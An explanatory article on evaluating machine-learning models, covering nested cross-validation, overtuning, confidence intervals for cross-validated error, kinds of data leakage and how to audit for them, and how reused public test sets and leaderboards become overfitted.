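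The bias also appears on real data and with few hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two hyperparameters of a classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. On every data set, tuning on all the data before cross-validating gave a lower estimated error than tuning afresh within each fold. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was often as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

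An optimistic method can therefore make one model falsely appear better than others. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when they tuned them all properly. But when they tuned one using a common shortcut, fixing its hyperparameters based on the first few divisions of the data, it scored significantly better than the other two.

### Tuning inside, testing outside

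The remedy is to treat tuning as part of fitting the model and to cross-validate the whole procedure. This takes two loops:

1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining cases, run a complete inner cross-validation for every candidate setting, and pick the best.
3. Fit a model with that setting to all the remaining cases, and test it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the losses.
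5. To get the final model, run the tuning procedure once on all the data.

Tuning may well select different settings in different outer folds. This is harmless because the average error across the outer folds estimates the error of the whole procedure, "tune, then fit", which step 5 applies to all the data. The inner loop needs (outer folds) × (inner folds) × (settings) fits (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026), so five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 settings require 2,500 fits.

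In Varma and Simon's experiments, two loops removed the optimism. The average error estimate for shrunken centroids on pure noise was 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the true error on pure noise is 50% for any number of samples. The leave-one-out flaw is a more likely cause. Their outer loop left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20, so the left-out sample's class was always the smaller one in training. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* shows that a second loop doesn't fix this flaw.

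Two loops are not always worth the extra computation. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that ordinary cross-validation is usually good enough for choosing a classifier. This is compatible with Varma and Simon's result, because error estimates can be too low for every candidate and still rank them well. A team can therefore tune with one loop if it will test the chosen model on a separate test set, but if it will publish the cross-validated error itself, it needs two loops or a correction that takes less computation, such as the one in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017). This method keeps every setting's out-of-fold predictions, picks the best setting on a bootstrap sample of the cases, scores it on the cases left out, and repeats, without fitting any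 more models.

### How often tuning picks a worse model

Using two loops of cross-validation corrects the reported error but doesn't prevent tuning from selecting poor settings. Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this by tuning a flexible classifier on 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 cases each. The cross-validated error kept falling as the search went on, but the average true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps, then began to rise because the search was fitting peculiarities of the sample.

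*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) re-analyses seven large public collections of tuning runs to measure how common overtuning is. A run is overtuned if its final setting has a higher test error than a setting that led the search earlier. Relative overtuning is this increase in error divided by the run's best improvement over the default setting, or over the first setting tried. If the default has a test error of 20%, an earlier leader had 15% and the final choice has 16%, the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the default or first setting.

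About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning ratio below 0.1. About 10% ended up worse than they started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable for those runs. The runs that ended up worse therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number of excluded runs that also ended up worse.

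The risk of overtuning varied widely. One collection had almost none, while in two others over half of the runs were overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they started. Schneider and colleagues modelled the odds of overtuning in a subset of 14,400 runs on data sets of 500 to 5,000 cases. Tuning with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single validation set lowered the odds by about 38%, and having 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered them by about 47%. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a popular tree-based method, as for a penalised linear model. Flexible models therefore need more careful tuning, and small data sets benefit from repeated cross-validation even though it takes more computation.

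### What cross-validation estimates

The error from step 5 of the k-fold algorithm may describe the fitting algorithm better than it describes the model from step 6. Bates and colleagues distinguish the true error of the model fitted to the data in hand from the average true error of models that the same fitting algorithm would produce from other samples of the same size. They prove that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average more accurately than it estimates the error of the model in hand.

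The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, with normally distributed noise. The fitted model's true error then depends on how far its coefficients are from the correct ones. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between outcomes and fitted values, because adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes changes the fitted coefficients but leaves every held-out error the same. Under these assumptions, the residuals are statistically independent of the coefficients, given the inputs. The cross-validated error therefore gives no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual for those inputs. Cross-validating a different data set, with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes, would estimate this model's error equally well.

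The same result holds for the bootstrap, for penalties like AIC's, and for a single split followed by refitting on all the data. The proof covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the error of the model actually fitted, and with penalised models the estimate tracked that error weakly. The distinction between that error and the algorithm's average error also matters less when cases far outnumber inputs, because all the models the algorithm might produce are then about equally good.

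The average error across training sets is the right measure for a researcher comparing two algorithms. A bank about to use one particular model would rather know that model's own error, which can differ noticeably from the average when there are few cases and many inputs.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The usual confidence interval treats the $n$ recorded losses as if they came from $n$ independent test cases. Bates and colleagues tested this interval on simulated data with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider to miss it only 10% of the time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found the same problem outside simulations, with nominal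 95% intervals covering the true value only 55% of the time, on average, over 1,833 data sets.

The losses are not independent because the folds share training data. With ten folds, any two training sets have eight-ninths of their cases in common, and a case that tests one model helped to train the other nine. An unusual case can therefore affect many of the losses at once. The true variance of the average loss therefore has three parts. With $s = n/k$ cases in each fold, it is

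$$\frac{v + (s-1)\,c_{\text{same}} + (n-s)\,c_{\text{other}}}{n}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of a single loss, $c_{\text{same}}$ is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $c_{\text{other}}$ is the covariance of two losses in different folds. The usual formula includes only the $v$ term. With 90 cases and ten folds, the weights on $v$, $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$ are 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90, so even a tiny covariance matters. In the simulation, the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate. An average correlation of 0.019 between losses is enough to produce that ratio.

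Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score can be calculated from the losses of a single run.

### Two methods called "nested cross-validation"

Bates and colleagues' solution is to run cross-validation many times on parts of the data and see how far off it is. They call this nested cross-validation, which is also the standard name for the two-loop tuning scheme above. The two methods have different purposes. The tuning scheme corrects the estimate of error for the choice of hyperparameters. The method of Bates and colleagues estimates how uncertain a cross-validated error is, and it chooses no hyperparameters. It works as follows:

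1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate on the other nine folds to get an estimated error.
3. Fit one model to all nine folds and measure its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Record the squared difference between these two numbers, and the sampling variance of the average loss in step 3.
5. Repeat for every fold and for 200 random divisions of the data. The average squared difference minus the average sampling variance estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

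The subtraction is necessary because the held-out fold gives only a noisy measurement of the model's true error, and that noise would otherwise be counted as error in the cross-validation estimate. In another simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, the new intervals missed the fitted model's true error 13% of the time, against 28% for the usual ones, and were about 1.5 times as wide. The method takes about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. These took ten seconds on a personal computer for the penalised regression but would be infeasible for a large neural network. If the model has hyperparameters to tune, each fit must include the tuning.

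### Intervals for other targets

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, use almost the usual formula, but their interval is for the average true error of the $k$ models fitted during cross-validation. They prove that the interval is correct in large samples if the algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training case barely changes the losses. On particle-physics and flight-delay data, with 700 to 11,000 training cases, the 95% intervals covered their target about 95% of the time and were narrower than the alternatives. Bates and colleagues caution that stability may fail in small samples with many inputs, which is where the usual intervals do worst. Because nobody will use the $k$ models themselves, the interval is mainly helpful when the final model is likely to be very similar to them.

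Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, estimate the error of one particular model. They split the data once, train the model on one part, and measure its error $\hat{R}_0$ on the other. They then repeat the split about 40 times at random, fitting a new model each time, to find the average error $\hat{\mu}$ of such models and the variance $\hat{\tau}^2$ of their true errors. The simpler of their two estimators is a weighted average:

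$$\hat{R} = \frac{\hat{R}_0/\hat{\sigma}_0^2 + \hat{\mu}/\hat{\tau}^2}{1/\hat{\sigma}_0^2 + 1/\hat{\tau}^2}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_0$ is the standard error of $\hat{R}_0$. Suppose the model's own test gives an error of 20% with a standard error of 4 points, and the other splits average 26%, with true errors that vary by about 2 points. The combined estimate is 24.8%, close to the average, because the model's own test is the noisier guide.

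This is consistent with what Bates and colleagues proved. The other splits show how well such models typically perform, and only the model's own test cases show whether it does better or worse. In simulations with 150 cases, Pan and colleagues' 95% intervals covered the true error 89% to 95% of the time for a continuous outcome, and the true AUC 85% to 93% of the time for a yes-or-no outcome. The gain in accuracy can be modest. For a random forest that predicted bicycle hire from 80 training records, the typical mistake in the estimated error was about 6% smaller than with the better of the two simple methods.

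| Method | The error it estimates | Extra fitting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues | That of the model fitted to all the data | About 1,000 times ordinary cross-validation | Cost |
| Bayle and colleagues | The average of the $k$ cross-validation models | None | Requires a stable algorithm |
| Pan and colleagues | That of one model fitted to part of the data | About 40 fits | Coverage a little low in small samples |
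| Single hold-out | That of one model fitted to part of the data | None | Wide interval unless the test set is large |

### When a single hold-out is better

Cross-validation adds little when data are plentiful. If a model's error rate is near 5%, a test set of 10,000 cases measures it to within about 0.4 percentage points. This requires only one fit and avoids the problems of overlapping training sets. If training takes weeks, one fit may also be all that a team has time for.

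A hold-out is also the more direct way to assess one finished model. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, testing the model itself was more accurate than using the cross-validated average when the test set was large and the training set small, but less accurate when the test set was small and the training set large. Stability also matters when comparing two algorithms. When Bayle and colleagues used less stable networks and forests, every test of whether one algorithm beat another gave too many false alarms, except the one based on a single hold-out.

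Cross-validation requires that every step of building the model can be repeated in each fold. Software can repeat a hyperparameter search, but an analyst who has spent weeks plotting the data, dropping variables and revising decisions can't repeat that work without remembering the cases that are supposed to be unseen. A test set held back from the start avoids this problem because the analyst never saw it while making those decisions.

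A hold-out works badly when there are very few cases. Bates and colleagues predicted crime rates from samples of 50 American communities and calculated intervals for the prediction error that should have missed the true value 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 34% of the time with a hold-out of ten communities followed by refitting on all 50, 24% with the usual cross-validation method, and 14% with their own method.

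Teams with enough data often tune by cross-validation within the training set and measure the chosen model's error once on the test set. Many then refit that model on all the data, including the test cases. Strictly, the measured error is that of the model before refitting, and a confidence interval around it is slightly too narrow for the refitted model. Bates and colleagues judge the difference too small to be a major worry in practice.

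## How does information about the test cases leak into training?

Holding back a test set only helps if the model is built without any information about the test cases. Leakage occurs when a model is built using information that will be unavailable at prediction time, including information about the test cases. It usually makes the test score too high, and often the problem can't be detected from the score alone.

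Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | A team reports its model's accuracy on the training data |
| Preprocessing on all the data | A team fills gaps in the training records using values from the test records |
| Feature selection on all the data | A team picks the 25 genes that best separate patients from healthy people, then splits the data |
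| Duplicates | The same record is in the training set and the test set |
| Inputs the model should not have | A model predicts hypertension from, among other things, the use of drugs for hypertension |
| Training on the future | A team trains a model on cases from 2020 and tests it on cases from 2015 |
| Related cases on both sides | Two tissue images come from one patient, one in each set |
| Unrepresentative test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

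An unrepresentative test set passes no information to the model, so it is not leakage under the definition above, but Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because it also inflates the score. Cases related in time or by group need special ways of splitting the data, which a later section covers.

### Preprocessing before the split

Preprocessing turns raw records into model inputs by filling in missing values, rescaling numbers, recoding categories and dropping columns. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) explains how to tell which of these steps can leak. A step can carry information from a test case to a training case only if it combines cases, as computing an average does. Converting pounds to kilograms can't leak because it handles each case alone.

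Scaling the inputs using all the cases leaks very little information about the test cases. Many methods need inputs of similar size, so modellers subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a data set has 1,000 cases, with 250 kept for testing. The mean over all 1,000 typically differs from the mean over the 750 training cases by about 2% of a standard deviation. This difference shifts every case by the same amount and involves no outcomes, so a model can learn almost nothing from it.

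Selecting inputs is much more dangerous because it uses the outcomes. Yang and colleagues generated 200 cases with 10,000 random inputs and a random yes-or-no outcome, so no model could do better than guessing. They kept the 25 inputs most strongly related to the outcome across all 200 cases. They then split the data and trained a model on 150 cases, and it scored 76% on the other 50.

Among 10,000 random inputs, the best 25 will each have a correlation of roughly 0.21 or more with the outcome, positive or negative, by chance. Because the selection used all 200 cases, these correlations hold in both the training and test cases. If Yang and colleagues had selected the inputs using only the 150 training cases, they would have found equally strong correlations there, but those correlations would not have held in the 50 test cases, and the score would have been close to 50%.

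Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of the cases in it. For example, a lender might replace each postcode with its past default rate. Suppose a postcode has two applicants, one in the training set who repaid and one in the test set who defaulted. The default rate is 0% in the training data but 50% in all the data, and the difference comes entirely from the test applicant's outcome. If the postcode had 50 applicants, that outcome would have a weight of only 1/50 in the average.

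Filling in missing values, or imputation, can leak information about the test cases, and the amount depends on the method. Replacing a gap with the median of its column leaks little because it uses no outcomes. Some methods instead predict the missing value from the other columns. If the outcome is one of those columns, the filled-in inputs of a test case will partly encode its outcome.

### Duplicates and inputs that record the outcome

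Duplicates can enter a data set when someone merges databases, or when modellers oversample, which means copying cases of a rare class to balance the classes. If they oversample before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. When labels are assigned by coin flip, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies about 50% of new cases correctly. If a fifth of the test cases have copies in the training set, the rule classifies all of those correctly, and its measured accuracy rises to about 60%.

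An input can also reveal the outcome when the split between training and test cases is clean. The hypertension study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite used hypertension drugs as an input. Patients who take these drugs almost certainly have hypertension, but undiagnosed patients will not be taking them. A lender would make the same mistake by predicting default from the number of debt-collection calls a borrower received, because that number is zero for every new applicant. Such an input is as informative in the test set as in the training set, so no method of splitting will detect it. Finding it requires knowing when each field in the database gets its value.

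### How common is leakage in published research?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that had found errors in research using machine learning. All 22 had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. Their running online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The count can't show how common leakage is, because they looked for reviews that reported errors. Rates vary widely between reviews. A review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, but its test score is not good evidence for it.

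### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research that predicts civil wars from features of a country, such as its income and form of government, to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Several papers had reported that random forests and boosted trees far outperformed logistic regression, the traditional linear method. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and only those four claimed that complex models did better.

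The table compares the leading complex model with the best logistic regression in each of the four, using figures from the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022).

| Paper | Measure | Complex model, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
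| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In the 2016 paper, the leak came from imputation. Over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no test values. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together, with a method that also used the outcome, so "peace" cases in the test set received values close to those of "peace" cases in the training set. For one important input, agricultural exports as a share of GDP, the real values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

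A random forest could exploit this because a tree can isolate a narrow band of values. Logistic regression has one coefficient per input, so its prediction can only rise or fall steadily as that input grows. The leak inflated its scores too, but by less. The corrected scores are still a poor guide to how well anyone can predict civil war, because almost all of the test set remains filled-in data, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse using it.

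Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, had the same leak because they reused the 2016 paper's filled-in data. Kaufman and colleagues instead included inputs that recorded the outcome. One was the estimated duration of the war, which is blank unless a war began, and others were codings of the same wars by other researchers. After correction, none of their models beat predicting that each year would be like the last, which was right 97.5% of the time.

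The evidence covers only four papers in one field. It shows that leakage can reverse a comparison between models as well as inflate their scores, but it doesn't show that complex models are useless for predicting conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Two published critiques of the 2016 paper had missed the imputation error, and it was still in the code that the paper's authors released in reply.

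### How much does each kind of leak add?

Two experiments in 2026 measured the effect of leaks by planting them deliberately. Each ran pairs of workflows on the same data and splits, one clean and one with a single leak, and recorded the difference in AUC. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth used 2,047 tabular data sets with yes-or-no outcomes and a median size of about 1,900 cases. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) used only eight data sets, two of them synthetic, but tested each with every combination of five kinds of leak, three kinds of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons.

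In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUC.

| Leak | Roth: average gain in points | Sharma: average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all the data | 0.0 (0.5 with only 50 cases) | −0.01 |
| Target encoding before the split | 2.1 | 2.42 |
| Feature selection before the split | 0.1 with fewer inputs than cases, 1.8 with more than one input per ten cases | 1.93 |
| Duplicates | 1.3 to 2.6 with 10% duplication, in flexible models | 1.52, with copies of 20% of the test cases |
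| Choosing among ten models by test score | 4.0 | Not tested |

The results agree closely where they overlap. Scaling on all the data, the mistake that textbooks warn about most, adds nothing measurable. Steps that use the outcomes, and copies of the same case in both the training and test sets, add roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on average. Sharma's averages are uncertain because they come from eight data sets. For example, the 95% interval for target encoding runs from 0.62 to 4.89 points.

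The effect of the leak also varied widely between data sets. In Sharma's experiment, target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs but 0.01 on a wine data set, where the clean AUC was already above 0.99 and had little room to rise. The leak also added less when more cases shared each category value. Sharma added a meaningless categorical variable to each data set and varied the number of cases per value. The leak added 5.87 points with two cases per value, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with 50, as one would expect if a test case's own outcome makes up a half, a tenth or a fiftieth of the encoded average.

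Peeking, or choosing a model by its test score, had the largest effect in the table. Roth tried ten configurations from a pool of 19, kept the one with the highest test score, and compared it with a clean procedure that picked one configuration at random. The gap averaged 0.040 and was positive in 92% of data sets. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in quality, because the best of ten models is often better than a random one. Roth estimates that noise made up about 90% of the gap at the median data-set size but only about 10% at 10,000 cases.

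That estimate assumes that running one algorithm with ten random seeds (the numbers that start its random choices) and reporting the best run produces a gain that is pure noise. Roth gives two values for this gain, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, so the 90% figure is shaky. Comparing the result with the same ten models chosen by cross-validation would have separated the two parts more cleanly.

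Roth uses far more data sets than Sharma and mostly tests leaks on the real inputs. Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of random noise before testing feature selection, which makes the mechanism easy to see but gives little indication of how much the mistake would inflate the results of an ordinary project. However, Sharma's clean and leaky pipelines differ in exactly one step, whereas Roth's measure of peeking also includes the effect of a change in the quality of the chosen model.

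Both experiments cover only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, and neither included neural networks, images or text. Neither tested the two leaks behind the civil-war errors, which were inputs that record the outcome and imputation that uses it. Sharma did not test data related in time or by group, and Roth included only 14 data sets with genuine timestamps and one with groups. Because Sharma and Roth planted the leaks themselves, their experiments cannot show how large accidental leaks tend to be.

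### Why flexible models gain most from duplicates

If a test case has an exact copy in the training set, a decision tree that can grow without limit may give the copy its own leaf and then reproduce its label for the test case. The effect is weaker in a random forest, because only about 63% of the trees train on the copy. In a five-nearest-neighbours classifier, the copy has one of the five votes. A logistic regression trained on hundreds of cases predicts the copied case about as well as any other, because one case barely changes the coefficients.

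Sharma's results fit this explanation. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 2.55 points for random forests, 1.35 for five nearest neighbours and 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth found that 10% duplication affected single decision trees the most of six methods and naive Bayes, a very rigid method, the least. The AUC gap between trees and logistic regression widened from 0.011 with 5% duplicates to 0.064 with 30%. A comparison on data with duplicates is therefore biased towards the model that memorises best.

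More flexible models are not always more affected by a leak. When Sharma selected inputs before the split, scores rose by about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but by only 0.74 for random forests. Sharma suggests that a forest can already ignore many irrelevant inputs, so it gains less from a selection step that used the test cases' outcomes.

### How to audit for leakage

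The main safeguard is to split the data first, then fit every step that uses information from multiple cases on the training data alone. In cross-validation, this means refitting the scaling, imputation, encoding and feature selection on the training folds each time, then applying them unchanged to the held-out fold. Software such as the pipelines in the Python library scikit-learn does this automatically for steps placed inside the pipeline, but it doesn't prevent leakage from steps run earlier, duplicates in the raw data, or inputs that record the outcome. Auditors need to look for identical records across the split and check that each input's value will exist when the prediction is made.

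Implausibly good results are another warning sign of leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes. What counts as implausible depends on the problem, so it helps to compare the model with a simple baseline. An accuracy of 99% is less remarkable if a rule that repeats last year's outcome scores 97.5%.

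A more direct test is to replace the outcomes with coin flips, rerun the entire procedure from the raw data several times, and check the AUC. If it stays well above 0.5, some step is using the test outcomes, as in Yang and colleagues' example. This test misses inputs that record the outcome, because the coin flips break the connection between them. Fitting a model to each input alone will often find these, since an input that predicts the outcome almost perfectly by itself is suspect. Neither check will reliably find a leak that raises the AUC by only 0.02 in a small data set, where chance alone can change it by more.

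Some leaks are visible in the code. Yang and colleagues built a tool that traces how data flow through a program without running it. It looks for test data used in training, preprocessing that combines training and test cases, and repeated use of one test set without a final test on fresh data. Its findings were correct 92.9% of the time in their evaluation, and it flagged nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Many of these leaks may have done little harm, because the tool flags scaling on all the data, which tends to be less harmful than feature selection on all the data.

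Notebook users can also mix training and test data by accident when they run blocks of code in the wrong order, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025). More recent detection tools are easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) is open source, and its successor, *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), works inside a popular code editor and suggests corrections, some written by a language model. Yang and colleagues' code analysis doesn't cover inputs that give away the outcome, or splits that ignore links between cases, because finding them requires understanding the data.

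Kapoor and Narayanan propose a checklist of 21 questions, the "model info sheet", in which researchers argue in writing that the training and test data stayed separate at every step, that each input is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population the claim is about. They report that the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers, although they already knew what the errors were when they made this assessment.

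*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a whole study with a checklist. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, in eight sections that run from the study's goals to the limits of its conclusions. According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* page, the leakage section requires researchers to justify that their study is free of the main sources of leakage. Researchers can use the checklist while designing a study, referees can request it, and journals can require it. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to help less where predictions are easy to check directly, for example by testing a proposed drug in a laboratory.

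The people who build a model fill in its info sheet themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance. Independent audits are a partial remedy. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and two independent reviewers scored how reproducible each paper was. They also checked each paper for nine kinds of design and reporting problems, not limited to leakage. They found 427 issues, and only one paper had none. Almost half of the papers gave too little information for anyone to reproduce them easily, so an auditor who suspected a leak often could not rerun the analysis to check.

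## Does a test set stay valid once it is public and reused?

Even if a team never trains on the test cases, each test score reveals a little about their hidden labels. Using earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is called adaptive reuse, gradually fits the team's models to that particular test set. This happens on a small scale when one team picks the model with the best test score, and on a large scale when thousands of people compare models on the same benchmark for years.

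For example, entrants in prediction contests on the website Kaggle receive the test inputs without the labels, submit their predictions, and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They can then change their models and submit again.

### An attack with random guesses

Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no test cases and the leaderboard shows the accuracy of every submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the problem could do this:

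1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%.
3. For each test case, take the majority answer of the 1,000 lists.
4. Submit the result.

The final submission will score about 60%, although its accuracy on new cases is 50%. The accuracy of a random list typically differs from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points, so the lists are right 50.4% of the time on average after step 2. On any one case, about 504 of the 1,000 lists will be right, give or take 16. The majority is right if more than 500 are, which happens about 60% of the time. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the expected score is

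$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last step matters far more than picking the luckiest list.

| Random submissions | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the union bound gives a margin of 2.3 points on 10,000 cases, but that margin doesn't cover this attack because the entrant built the majority vote from the scores. Each of the 1,000 scores could have fallen on either side of 50%, so there were $2^{1000}$ possible votes. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 18.7 points, which is wider than the 10 points the attack gains.

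Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would score about 57% here. They simulated it on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The majority vote scored much better than chance on those 4,000 and stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which made no difference, because on 4,000 cases rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 percentage points to hide the information the attack needs.

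### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that sits between the analyst and the test set, which they call the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can only ask questions about the holdout, such as "how accurate is this model?" The algorithm starts with a threshold, for example 0.04, and a budget $B$. It handles each question as follows:

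1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between the two with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout answer with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

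The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. An analyst therefore can't learn enough about individual cases to fit a model to them. Questions whose training answer was already about right don't count towards the algorithm's limit, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

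Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random inputs and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst kept inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, its reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the inputs carried a weak signal, and the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

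Thresholdout worked in a simulation with a holdout of 10,000 cases, but the proof doesn't cover a holdout of that size. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the constants in their theorem require about 17 million holdout cases. They say the constants are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in the simulation than the proof requires.

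### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is simpler because a leaderboard only has to track the best model so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps each entrant's best score and treats a new submission as follows:

1. Compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, publish the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
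3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

An error rate can only fall by a margin of 0.01 about 100 times before it reaches zero. This limits the number of possible sequences of feedback, so a union bound over them is enough to guarantee accuracy. Under the random-guess attack, we would expect only seven or eight of 1,000 lists to beat every earlier one, even with no margin, so the attacker learns something useful about those few lists instead of all of them.

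With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error after $k$ submissions on $n$ test cases grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error bound is proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 test cases, going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions increases the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error tenfold and the Ladder's bound by about 9%.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they used it to rescore 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm when participants compete honestly, but not that it helps, because the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

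*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test sample is small. Entrants can also open several accounts to get more feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

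By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the public ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade. To check the effect of this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

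| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

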